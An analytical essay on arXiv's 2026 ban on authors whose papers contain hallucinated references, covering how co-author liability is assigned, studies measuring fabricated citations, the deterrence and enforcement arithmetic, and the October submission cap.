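Papers from large particle-physics experiments list thousands of people, most of whom did not write any of the text. Suppose a postdoctoral researcher in a collaboration of 3,000 uploads a paper in the collaboration's name without internal review, and the paper contains hallucinated references. arXiv would trust the collaboration to identify the researcher and impose the main sanction, rather than ban all 3,000 members. arXiv would then inspect the researcher's later submissions closely and might suspend the researcher itself.

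Sigurðsson told CERN Courier he had dealt with several instances in which a member had bypassed a collaboration's internal process, or people with no connection to a collaboration had listed it without telling it. He did not say whether any of the papers contained unchecked AI output.

His answer works well when one person broke the collaboration's rules, but it doesn't cover a paper that passed internal review with a false reference still in it. The collaboration had cleared that paper for posting, and the person who uploaded it may have had no other part in it. arXiv could ask the collaboration who added the reference, or accept a correction and ban nobody. Either would be more sensible than suspending the uploader, but arXiv has not committed to either.

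The exception is also hard to reconcile with the wording of the policy, which makes each author individually responsible however many there are, but it is easier to justify on practical grounds. Banning 3,000 physicists over an error in one reference would keep most of an experiment's results off arXiv for a year, even though almost none of them could have prevented it. Large collaborations also have internal review and can discipline their own members, which an informal group of five authors cannot.

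ICMJE makes no such allowance for large groups. It says every named author should approve the final manuscript and have full confidence in the other authors' work. A group may instead publish under a collective name and list some members as non-author contributors. If physicists did that, far fewer people would be responsible for each paper, but many who built or ran the experiment would lose the authorship credit they now receive.

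### The odds for a prolific co-author

The risk grows with the number of papers a person signs. Assume, purely for illustration, that 0.5% of papers contain a fault that could lead to a ban, and that each paper's risk is independent of the others. The probability that a researcher with 20 papers in a year is on at least one faulty paper is

1 − 0.995^20 ≈ 0.095,

or about 9.5%. For a student with two papers it is about 1%.

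A faulty paper leads to a ban only if arXiv finds the fault. If it found one in ten, the prolific researcher's chance of a ban would be about 1% a year. The formula also assumes independence, so it greatly understates the risk for a professor whose whole group pastes in chatbot bibliographies and greatly overstates it for one whose group takes every reference from a reliable database.

Checking every reference in her 20 papers would take the researcher a little over 13 hours a year, assuming 40 references per paper and a minute for each, which is modest for that many papers. If she caught nine in ten of the faults before submission, her chance of being on a faulty paper would fall from 9.5% to about 1%.

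It would be wasteful, however, for every author to check the references. If Hale and her 11 colleagues each checked the same 40, they would spend a combined eight hours instead of 40 minutes. Two independent checkers who each caught nine in ten false references would together miss only one in 100. The other ten authors would add almost nothing by checking too, so they would do better to make sure that the two had finished.

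### Whether everyone should pay

Joint liability gives every author a reason to make sure someone checks the paper, even if they don't check it themselves. If only the person who pasted in a reference faced the ban, a senior author would have less reason to ask where it came from. Co-authors could also assume that somebody else had checked, which is riskier when all of them face a one-year ban.

A joint ban also makes scapegoating pointless, because every co-author is banned no matter who takes the blame. arXiv sees only the finished submission, not the drafts or chatbot conversations, so it usually can't tell who was careless. If it banned only the person who uploaded the paper, laboratories could have their students upload papers. If it banned only whoever admitted the mistake, a professor might press a student to confess.

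The rule protects students from taking the blame for their supervisors, but it also punishes them for their supervisors' mistakes. luispedro argues that responsibility should go to the people who have the power to change things. Weber could not have forced Costa to show her the final bibliography, but Costa could have insisted on seeing Weber's. He also points out that corresponding authors in the life sciences get more of the credit for a paper, which is a reason for them to bear more of the penalty. His fear that a junior author could never again be a normal co-author on arXiv was reasonable in May, before Sigurðsson described the three-paper limit.

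The papers that lead to bans will often have few authors, since Zhao and colleagues found hallucinated references especially common among small and early-career teams. In a team of two or three, anyone can read the whole paper and look up its references, and luispedro himself describes such authors as intimately aware of its content. The case for joint liability is therefore strongest for small teams, where arXiv is likely to apply it most, except when it falls on students who could not safely challenge a supervisor.

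The ICMJE's accountability criterion would allow a finer distinction. Authors must agree to answer for the whole work by making sure that any doubt about the accuracy or honesty of a part is investigated and resolved. They must also be able to say which co-authors are responsible for which other parts, and trust their integrity. Hale could meet this standard without having written or mastered the introduction. If a moderator questioned the invented article, she would have to help find out how it got there and have it corrected.

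arXiv's policy makes her fully responsible for the false reference from the moment her name is on the paper, and her response to a complaint makes no announced difference to the ban. A rule closer to the ICMJE's would have arXiv ask all the authors for an explanation before it decided on a penalty. It could then ban those who ignored the question or had known about the unchecked output, and give the others a warning. This would cost staff time and bring back some of the pressure on students to take the blame, so it would suit a team of 12 better than a student and supervisor.

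arXiv could extend its arrangement with physicists to other large teams. A genetics consortium of 60 with a publications committee can trace an error to one member and discipline that person, just as a physics collaboration of 3,000 can. Banning the consortium's other 59 members would be hard to defend when arXiv would spare the rest of the physics collaboration.

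## How common hallucinated references are and how many arXiv catches

In August 2025, about one in 256 arXiv references was hallucinated, by the best available estimate, and moderators were stopping only about a fifth of the hallucinated references submitted. Both figures come from a study that Zhao and colleagues released in May 2026, the month of Dietterich's announcement. One of the six authors is Paul Ginsparg, arXiv's founder, who has an interest in its reputation, though the results are unfavorable to arXiv. His involvement probably explains how the team got rejected submissions, which arXiv does not publish.

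### How the team counted

Zhao and colleagues collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers dating from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical journal articles.

| Collection | Papers | References | Hallucinated share, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
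| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (mainly social science and law preprints) | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (a 10% sample) | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The last number must be scaled up to the whole archive, because the sample alone would yield fewer than 1,000 a month.

The team counted a reference as non-existent only if its title matched nothing in two large indexes or Google Scholar, allowing for small differences in wording. Zhao, Wang and colleagues' *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* gives the full rules. The team excluded the 18.2% of references without titles, so the results are less informative about fields where references usually omit titles.

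Such a search also fails to find real works that no index lists, so the team counted only the increase in failures since November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. The share of references with no match had been fairly steady until then, and the team assumed that none of those early failures were LLM hallucinations. If three references in 1,000 had no match in November 2022 and seven in 1,000 have none now, the team would estimate that four in 1,000 are hallucinated. It also adjusted for the journals and conferences that authors cited, because a growing habit of citing poorly indexed journals would otherwise have looked like hallucination.

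Anything else that made references harder to find after 2022 could still inflate the estimate. To test this, eight students searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each of the four collections. The share they judged non-existent agreed with the statistical estimate for every collection, though a sample of 100 has a margin of error of up to about ten percentage points.

The method also misses some hallucinations. For example, it counts a real title with invented authors as a match, and it can do the same with a fake reference that several papers have copied. Zhao and colleagues therefore think their estimates are very likely too low.

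They estimated that the four collections would contain 146,932 hallucinated references for 2025. Their data ended in August, so they projected the rest of the year by fitting an exponential curve to the monthly numbers. In August, almost two thirds of the estimated hallucinations were in PubMed Central and about a quarter were on arXiv.

### The rise on arXiv

arXiv's rate began to climb in 2023 and rose most steeply from mid-2024. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, give 0.39% as arXiv's rate for 2025, but it is the rate for August. The average for the year up to then was presumably lower.

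Hallucinated references began rising steeply in mid-2024, more than a year after researchers took up ChatGPT for writing in early 2023. Maxim Topaz, who led a separate audit of biomedical papers, attributes the delay to the 100 to 200 days that journals take to publish. That can't be the main reason on arXiv, which saw the same rise but posts most papers within days. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the cause may be newer AI search tools and research assistants, which assemble reference lists automatically. This explanation fits arXiv better, but they did not test it.

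Computer science had a markedly higher rate of hallucinated references than arXiv's other fields. The team also found more of them in subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of LLM use. The correlation was moderate, at 0.44 with one detection method and 0.36 with another. It supports the view that LLMs are behind much of the rise, but it can't show where any particular reference came from.

The false references are spread across many papers, with few in each. Over the study period, the share of arXiv papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. Together, these increases amount to at least 37 more affected papers per 1,000, or about one in 27. At the same rate, about 1,500 of the papers submitted in September 2026 would have had at least one false reference.

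### Newcomers and solo authors

Zhao and colleagues compared papers containing unmatched references with others from the same month and field, then estimated how authors whose papers had hallucinated references differed from the rest. On arXiv, the last author on such a paper had published 62.1% fewer papers before 2023 and was much more likely to have published none. By 2025 the gap had largely closed, because these authors' output had grown almost twice as fast as the comparison group's.

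The team suggests that LLMs let inexperienced or careless researchers produce many more papers. But it apparently compiled arXiv authors' records from arXiv papers alone, so a senior biologist who had always published elsewhere would look like a beginner. Even so, the pattern gives moderators some reason to check newcomers' papers more closely, as they already do.

Hallucination rates also fell sharply as teams got larger, and solo authors had some of the highest rates. *Recent Reversal in Single-Authored Papers* (2026) reports that solo authors wrote 14.11% of arXiv submissions in the second quarter of 2026, up from 10.50% a year earlier. Unless solo authors have become more careful, this change alone would raise arXiv's overall hallucination rate. The submission cap may reverse the growth in solo papers' share, because solo authors, unlike teams, can't divide their uploads among several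 people.

### What moderation stops

To find out how many hallucinated references moderation stops, Zhao and colleagues examined the references in 30,981 rejected submissions from January 2022 to August 2025. By the end of that period, 2.2% of the references in rejected papers were hallucinated. They report that this is 4.5 times the rate in posted papers, but dividing it by the 0.39% for posted papers gives 5.6, so they probably used a slightly different estimate for posted papers in that comparison.

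An estimated 78.8% of non-existent references passed moderation and appeared on arXiv. The other 21.2% were in papers that arXiv rejected. Rejected papers have many more of them on average, but arXiv accepts far more papers than it rejects, so most of the references still get through. For example, if arXiv rejected one paper in 20, and that paper had five non-existent references while the other 19 had one each, it would stop five of the 24, or 21%.

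Moderators seldom read the reference list, so the estimate does not measure how well they recognise a hallucinated reference. The estimate also predates arXiv's restriction on computer science survey articles, its tighter endorsement rules and the ban. The survey restriction may have helped in particular, because surveys have long reference lists and authors often use AI to compile them.

Journals removed an even smaller share of hallucinated references from the papers they accepted. The team traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references and estimated that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions. A paper can therefore meet arXiv's peer-review condition and still contain a false reference. The sample does not include rejected preprints, so journals may have kept out other hallucinated references by rejecting whole papers.

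### The figure of one paper in 277

In the first seven weeks of 2026, one in 277 biomedical papers in PubMed Central contained a fabricated reference, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). The rate was one in 458 in 2025 and one in 2,828 in 2023. The 2026 figure comes from Topaz's audit, which *The Lancet* published as a letter on 7 May 2026, a week before Dietterich's thread. Some reports wrongly apply it to arXiv papers.

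CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that Topaz and his colleagues at Columbia University scanned 2.5 million papers from January 2023 to February 2026 and verified 97.1 million references. They followed each reference's DOI or PubMed number and compared the result with the details in the paper. If the two did not match and the title was in none of the major databases, they counted the reference as fabricated. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

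The count excludes invented references that have no identifier, and LLMs do not always supply one. According to Practical Neurology, the team also estimated how often its flags were correct but not how many fabrications it missed. The count is therefore a minimum, and probably well below the true number. Zhao and colleagues estimated twice as many hallucinated references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone as Topaz's team found in more than three years.

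Reports of the audit also confuse the number of fabricated references with the number of papers containing them. 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, an interview with Topaz, gives 56.9 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in early 2026. One paper in 277 was affected, or 36 per 10,000, so each affected paper averaged about 1.6 fabricated references. The twelvefold increase that many reports quote is in fabricated references per paper, while the share of papers affected rose about tenfold.

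Topaz told 林 that the audit showed references were being fabricated but not why, and that the causes could include paper mills as well as AI. He became interested in the subject after using an AI tool to polish a commentary. He had checked all the references, but a journal editor found a false one he had missed. In the audit, review articles had about 57% more fabricated references per paper than other articles, and in one 2025 cancer-surgery paper, 18 of the 30 references the team checked were fabricated. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the flagged papers had not been corrected.

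### Counts at computer science conferences

Conference papers are closer to what arXiv's computer science section receives. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight AI and computer security conferences from 2020 to 2025. Its software flagged 2,530 references, and 16 people spent about a month checking them by hand. They confirmed that 739 were invalid. These appeared in 604 papers, or 1.07% of those checked.

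Most of that 1.07% probably has nothing to do with LLMs. Nearly half of the period came before ChatGPT, and 136 of the invalid references were to real works with wrong details. Sixteen papers cited a real article on a method called AugMix under the same wrong title, which OpenReview's citation button also supplied. The share of papers with an invalid reference averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. If the earlier average reflects ordinary error, the excess in 2025 was 0.72 percentage points, or about 105 of that year's 14,607 papers.

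*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found a steeper rise at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three conferences on language technology. It examined all 17,842 papers from 2024 and 2025, including workshop papers, and found hallucinated references in 295. Of these, 20 were from 2024 (0.28% of that year's papers) and 275 were from 2025 (2.59%). The share was 3.7% at EMNLP 2025, the last of the six meetings.

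They looked only at references that mentioned arXiv or one of the field's conferences, so they missed invented articles in other journals. But they counted a reference to a recognisable work as hallucinated if at least two key details were wrong, while Zhao and colleagues would often have accepted it. Software flagged 2,950 papers, and manual checks confirmed a hallucinated reference in one in ten. The share confirmed was about 5% for papers with a single flag and 77% for those with four or more.

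Four months before arXiv announced the ban, Sakai and colleagues advised against penalising authors immediately for a hallucinated reference alone. They argued that authors might have copied the reference from Google Scholar or a reference manager, and that conferences should first agree on preventive measures, such as tools for checking a paper before submission.

### Counts from companies that sell detectors

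GPTZero's count of 100 fabricated references in 53 NeurIPS papers seems reasonable, even though the company sells detection software and benefits commercially if the problem looks large. NeurIPS accepted about 5,300 main-track papers for 2025, so the 53 are about 1%, below the 1.61% that Xu and colleagues found across eight conferences that year. GPTZero also published the references, so anyone can check them.

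The company's figures for ICLR 2026, another large machine-learning conference, are harder to interpret because they count suspected hallucinations, and nobody has published how many were confirmed. Naddaf and Quill report that GPTZero screened more than 700,000 references in submissions and flagged 9,000 for people to check. The organisers said that about 1,000 manuscripts contained flagged references and that they had rejected any with confirmed hallucinations, but would not say how many.

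Nature's own analysis relied on software from Grounded AI, which sells reference screening to publishers. The company's commercial interest matters less here because Nature's reporters checked publications by hand. They confirmed a problem in 65, and from these Nature estimated that more than 110,000 of the 7 million publications of 2025 might be affected. The estimate is rough because it extends results from five large publishers to all publishers. It could well be too low, because the reporters did not check the publications that the software ranked as less suspicious.

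### Why the rates differ

| Measurement | What counted as a fault | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, arXiv | Title not found, above the November 2022 level | 0.39% of references, August 2025 |
| Topaz and colleagues, PubMed Central | Identifier did not match and title not found | 0.36% of papers, early 2026 |
| Xu and colleagues, eight AI and security conferences | Title not found or substantially wrong | 1.61% of papers, 2025 |
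| Sakai and colleagues, three language-technology conferences | Work not found, or at least two key details wrong | 2.59% of papers, 2025 |

The first two rates look almost identical but use different units. The arXiv papers in Zhao and colleagues' data had about 30 references each. If 0.39% of references were hallucinated and they fell at random, the proportion of papers with at least one would be

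1 − 0.9961^30 ≈ 0.11,

or 11%. The real proportion is lower because hallucinated references cluster in some papers, but it is still far above one in 277.

Field also makes a difference. Language-technology researchers were early users of LLMs, and their conferences have a higher rate of hallucinated references than the broader group that Xu and colleagues studied. But Sakai and colleagues also counted more kinds of error, so field alone may not explain the gap.

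Whether a reference counts as hallucinated often depends on the definition. One NeurIPS paper on GPTZero's list cites a real article about a web-browsing agent called WebVoyager but names its authors as John Doe and Jane Smith. GPTZero counts this as a hallucination. Zhao and colleagues would not, because the title exists. Xu and colleagues also matched only titles, so their software would have accepted the reference.

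False positives would distort the rates most if researchers relied on software alone. Badalova and Mayr tried five free reference checkers on 104 references from three documents. The tools wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the 71 sound references. RefChecker found 32 of the 33 problematic references but also flagged half of the sound ones. Three documents are too few to give reliable error rates, but counting every flagged reference would clearly exaggerate the problem. Xu, Sakai and their colleagues avoided this by checking flagged references by hand, and Zhao and colleagues by subtracting the earlier error rate.

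### Measurements since the announcement

*Testing Our Foundations* (September 2026), a study of computing-education research, confirmed 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers after manual checks of 464 candidates. At the field's main conference, the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the number of hallucinated references rose from three in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in the 2026 proceedings. The 2026 symposium took place in February, so the increase can't be used to judge the effect of arXiv's ban.

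There appears to be no published comparison of arXiv before and after 14 May 2026. Zhao and colleagues' data end nearly nine months earlier, when the rate was still rising. Other researchers could use public data to extend this analysis of posted papers, but they would need arXiv's rejected submissions to tell whether moderators now stop more than a fifth of hallucinated references.

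## Whether the ban deters careless authors

Most hallucinated references get past arXiv's moderators, so the ban cannot reduce them much unless it makes authors check their papers before submitting. Dietterich told Nature that arXiv was publicising its sanctions as a deterrent.

Reese Richardson, a research-integrity specialist at Northwestern University, doubts that the ban can work at arXiv's scale. He told Times Higher Education that thousands of manuscripts with hallucinated references would appear on arXiv every year. Pursuing all of them would require arXiv's staff to decide each case and answer the appeals. If arXiv pursues only some, careless authors may face so little risk of punishment that they have hardly any reason to check their references.

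### What full enforcement would cost

Zhao and colleagues' figures imply that about 1,500 of the papers arXiv received in September 2026 had at least one hallucinated reference. At that rate, arXiv would receive about 18,000 such papers a year. If the moderator and the section chair together spent an hour on each, reviewing them would take 18,000 hours a year, or the full-time work of ten people. Split among nearly 300 volunteer moderators, that would add about 60 hours a year to each moderator's normal work.

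An hour per case is probably too little, because moderators also have to rule out false alarms. Sakai and colleagues found that only one flagged paper in ten was a real case. At that rate, if each false alarm took ten minutes, the nine false alarms would add an hour and a half to every real case, and the total would rise to 45,000 hours. If one case in five led to a two-hour appeal, arXiv would need another 7,200 hours.

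Extra staff could do the searching, but a section chair must still confirm the evidence in every case. At least half of the cases would be in computer science. Even at ten minutes per case, that section's volunteer chair would spend 1,500 hours a year on them, which is most of a full-time job.

If the ban succeeded, arXiv would have fewer cases to handle because more authors would check their papers. But arXiv can't pursue every offending paper now, so the ban has to deter people who know they probably won't be punished.

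### When checking is worth an author's time

An author who cares only about avoiding the ban will check the references when

q × p × L > c.

Here q is the probability that an unchecked reference list contains a fake, p is the probability that arXiv catches the fake and bans the author, L is the author's loss from a ban, and c is the effort that checking takes. The left side is the author's expected loss from not checking.

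Suppose that one unchecked reference list in ten contains a fake, that a ban does the author as much harm as losing 200 working hours, and that checking takes two hours, including time to follow up doubtful references. Then q × L is 20 hours, and p, the chance that an offending paper leads to a ban, must exceed 2/20, or 10%, to make checking worthwhile. With 18,000 offending papers a year, arXiv would have to impose bans over about 1,800 of them, or 35 a week.

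These inputs are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them:

| Author | q | L | c | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author above | 10% | 200 hours | 2 hours | 10% |
| The same author with a reference checker | 10% | 200 hours | 15 minutes | 1.25% |
| Someone who seldom posts on arXiv | 10% | 10 hours | 2 hours | 200%, so the ban cannot deter |
| Someone whose AI tool rarely invents references | 1% | 200 hours | 2 hours | 100%, so the ban cannot deter |

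Most of the 15 minutes in the second row goes to looking up false alarms, at five minutes each. At the rate Tay found, a list of 40 would produce about three. The program does the rest almost at once. If the checker missed one fake in ten, p would have to exceed about 1.4%. arXiv could reach that by imposing bans for 250 papers a year, or about five a week, which seems manageable even at two and a half hours per case.

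Checkers that take little time to use therefore help much more than a harsher penalty could. arXiv would have to raise L to 1,600 hours, most of a working year, to make the first author check by hand when p is only 1.25%.

The formula leaves out every reason to check except the ban. Many authors will check even if arXiv never bans anyone, because they would be ashamed of a fake reference or fear that a conference would reject the paper for it. The ban matters for the rest, but the third row of the table is a problem because many papers with hallucinated references come from newcomers to arXiv. Some newcomers hope to post regularly and would lose a lot if banned, but others want only a single line on a CV and would lose almost nothing once the paper is up.

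Authors also act on what they believe p and L to be. Someone who has never heard of the ban won't be deterred by it, and its absence from arXiv's moderation page makes it more likely that authors haven't heard of it. Readers who mistook the peer-review condition for a lifetime ban probably overestimated L. arXiv could make the risk more concrete by publishing the yearly number of bans, without names, though a very small number would reassure careless authors.

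Deterrence can also reinforce itself, because when fewer papers offend, arXiv can handle a larger share of them. If arXiv has time for 1,800 cases a year and 18,000 papers offend, p is 10%. If a burst of publicity cut the number of offending papers to 6,000, the same effort would raise p to 30%. If offending papers instead doubled to 36,000 along with submissions, p would fall to 5%.

A small penalty may work better than a large one if authors are much more likely to receive it. Suppose arXiv's software checked every reference list and returned papers with the titles it could not find. A delay might take only five hours of the author's time. But if one unchecked list in ten contained a fake and the software caught four fakes in five, the expected loss from not checking would be 0.1 × 0.8 × 5 = 0.4 hours, or 24 minutes, which is more than the 15 minutes a check takes. Authors would also handle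 the false alarms, which they can resolve faster than anyone else.

### The record since May 2026

arXiv does not appear to have published any count of bans or appeals in the six months after Dietterich's thread. The only report of actual bans comes from 澎湃新闻, which relayed an October article in Nature. It said that in May the platform had banned a group of authors whose papers had hallucinated references, but gave no number.

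That sentence may well be a loose paraphrase of the announcement, since it comes at the end of a list of arXiv's measures against poor submissions. Gault gave the same list in October and wrote that in May arXiv "said it would ban researchers". So the Chinese report is weak evidence that arXiv banned anyone that month.

Sigurðsson's account in CERN Courier of the three-paper limit is better evidence that arXiv does suspend people, because he described what typically happens. But nobody banned in May could have completed a one-year ban by July, so he must have been drawing on earlier suspensions or describing a planned procedure.

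Outsiders can't count cases by watching the site, because an author under a ban looks the same as one with nothing to post, and papers that arXiv declines leave no public record. Without a count, p is impossible to estimate. If there were twenty cases a year, p would be about 0.1%, too low to deter even the author with a reference checker. It would rise to 11% with two thousand cases, which is enough to deter the author who checks by hand.

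### If a few people write most of the bad papers

Brian Nosek directs the Center for Open Science, which runs the server OSF Preprints. He told Nature he had informal evidence that a small number of people produce a substantial portion of the "AI slop" (low-quality AI-generated material). Dietterich has said much the same about arXiv.

If they are right, a low p is less of a problem. Suppose that arXiv catches only 1% of offending papers. The probability that it catches someone who submits 20 of them in a year is

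1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.18,

against 1% for someone who submits one. At a p of 10%, the prolific author's risk is 88%. A ban then keeps out that author's other papers for a year, even if the author would have gone on submitting them regardless of the risk. arXiv could cut the volume of bad papers this way without deterring anyone.

Hallucinated references are not a reliable sign of slop. Most papers that contain them have only a few, which may mean that many ordinary researchers slip occasionally. Someone who produces many worthless papers, on the other hand, may leave no proof of carelessness in any of them. arXiv could check its own records to see how many of the offending papers come from the same people.

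### Posting elsewhere

Natalie Khalil objected in Nature that the ban treats a symptom rather than the root cause, because banned researchers will carry on elsewhere. Dietterich replied that this does not oblige arXiv to host their work. He is right about arXiv, whose readers and moderators benefit wherever the paper ends up. The scientific literature benefits much less, because another server may host the same paper with its false references.

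Displacement also weakens the deterrent, since L is small for anyone content to use a different server. But the alternatives have become more restrictive. OSF Preprints paused submissions indefinitely in August 2025, according to *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually* (Cutts, 2026). SocArXiv, a social science server, takes at most one paper per author per week, 澎湃新闻 reported. Its director, Philip Cohen, said that people sometimes have good reason to upload three papers at once, but that several in quick succession are usually a sign of AI slop.

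A weekly limit would do little to stop a banned arXiv author who has only one careless paper to post. If servers shared the results of reference checks, a paper that arXiv had declined would face the same objection on the next server. Sharing the names of banned authors would be a stronger deterrent, but every mistaken ban would then affect the author on other servers too.

### Removing the traces

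The ban gives authors a reason to remove the evidence of unchecked AI use, which is easier than improving the research. A search for stock chatbot phrases takes seconds, and a reference checker finds most invented titles. The Chinese technology journalist 闻乐 (2026) recalls that Raphael Wimmer, a researcher in human–computer interaction, used an AI tool to produce, in 54 seconds, a paper on an experiment he had never performed. If the references in such a paper are real and it contains no leftover remarks from the chatbot, the ban doesn't apply to it.

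Removing an invented reference helps readers, who might otherwise waste time looking for the work or copy it into another bibliography. Deleting a chatbot's offer to shorten a paragraph does no harm. But if an author finds a chatbot's request for real numbers to replace the illustrative ones in a table, and deletes the request but keeps the numbers, the paper becomes more dangerous, because readers have lost the only warning that the data are invented.

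arXiv would lose something too. Hallucinated references are much more common in rejected papers, so they help to identify papers with other faults. As authors clean up their bibliographies, moderators will have to find those faults by reading more closely, which takes far longer.

### Gatekeeping on a server for unreviewed work

Richardson also pointed out that arXiv's stated mission is to share research quickly and freely, not to check its quality. It is assumed to host work that has not been peer reviewed or edited. But he added that in computer science and AI, a complete paper on arXiv can itself bring status, as a journal or conference paper traditionally did.

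The ban itself does not conflict much with this mission. Authors can still post a speculative theory or a negative result if they have read their own text and looked up their references. It is much harder to answer luispedro's objection that the peer-review condition contradicts the idea of a preprint.

The status Richardson describes tempts people to post papers that nobody needs, but it also makes the ban a stronger deterrent. It raises L, because a researcher whose career depends on arXiv papers loses more from a one-year ban.

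### The submission cap

On 1 October 2026, arXiv introduced a submission cap for everyone to address the pace of submissions, which the ban does not limit. Boboris explained in the announcement that before AI there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could produce independent papers, and moderators restricted only submitters well above it. With AI tools, she wrote, that limit is "now up for debate". The cap gives arXiv time to work out what pace is reasonable.

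Each submitter may send two papers per calendar month across all categories and have three active at once. 闻乐 reports that the limit on active papers dates from 2024. A declined paper counts toward the monthly limit because moderators have spent time on it, but a paper that the submitter deletes before arXiv announces it does not. arXiv makes no exception for conference deadlines. telescoper could not tell from arXiv's FAQ whether new versions of old papers count.

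The ban requires proof of carelessness in a particular paper, and many of the papers that overload moderators contain no such proof. In the announcement, which Gault quoted, arXiv complained of thin papers with a narrow scope, dense AI-written papers, and "salami papers", in which researchers slice one study into several articles. A paper can be worthless even if its author has checked every line. Even good papers add to the load, since someone whose AI agents produce ten a month needs ten times as much moderation as someone who writes one. The cap limits all of these papers without requiring evidence against anyone.

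Authors also have a modest reason to be careful, since a declined paper uses up half of their monthly allowance. They have a reason to check again after uploading, because they can delete a faulty paper and keep that half of the allowance.

Avasthi (2026), who supports preprints and disclosed that she had drafted her post with the AI model Claude, argues that arXiv has aimed the cap at the wrong people. She writes that if a small share of authors causes the strain, arXiv should act against them. The cap makes a laboratory with three papers to show for two years' work wait, but a paper mill can get around it by rotating its submitters. She also objects that an author can lose one of two places because of a volunteer's judgement call, and that arXiv gives no criteria for lifting the cap.

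Her argument is strong for prolific individuals and people with a deadline, but most researchers will rarely notice the cap. Siddhesh Zādéy of Columbia University told Nature that it would not suppress research, because even two preprints a month take considerable work. The laboratory in Avasthi's example could post all three papers in a month by having a second member submit one. Sigurðsson conceded that the cap slows the release of some good papers.

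Avasthi wants arXiv to prioritize papers that come with raw data, code and a version history, which honest researchers already have and others would struggle to fake in bulk. This would catch Wimmer's imaginary experiment better than a reference check, but it would suit experimental work more than mathematics, where there may be no data to attach. Cutts, by contrast, sees some merit in slowing down. She compares the cap to a pen-pal app that made her think harder about what she wrote by delaying every message, and she points out that publishing more does not necessarily mean more progress.

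### Why submission totals can't show whether the ban works

| Period | Submissions to arXiv |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared | 17,271 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| March to July 2026 | About 30,000 a month |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |
| October 2026 | 42,152 |

Submissions rose by about a third between July and September, after arXiv announced the ban. They rose again in October, to a record, despite the cap, according to Times Higher Education. These increases alone don't show that either measure has failed.

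Submission totals are a poor measure of the ban's effect because the ban concerns how carefully authors check their papers. If every author began looking up references, hallucinated references would almost disappear while submissions kept rising. AI tools also make papers faster to write, so the total can grow even if arXiv bans hundreds of careless authors. Nobody knows how many papers arXiv would have received without the ban.

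October's record of 42,152 submissions is weak evidence even against the cap. At two each, that total requires at least 21,000 submitters, and it can keep growing if more people submit one or two papers or if co-authors divide the uploading. The cap could still have stopped the most prolific individuals, but checking this would require the number of submissions per person.

In the two years to September 2026, submissions to arXiv's artificial-intelligence category grew more than sixfold, while submissions to the other categories roughly doubled. Gault reported the sixfold growth for computer science as a whole, but 闻乐 and Avasthi both reported it for the artificial-intelligence category alone. The rate of hallucinated references across arXiv could therefore rise even if the ban made computer scientists more careful, because a field with many such references now makes up a larger share of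 submissions.

arXiv had published no quantitative evidence for its restriction on review articles in computer science. Antoniak's analysis showed that the restriction could halve the number of papers in one category, Computers and Society, while affecting others far less. A similar study of the ban would compare the share of papers with hallucinated references in each field before and after 14 May 2026. It would have only four and a half months of data after that date before the cap began to change who submits and how often.
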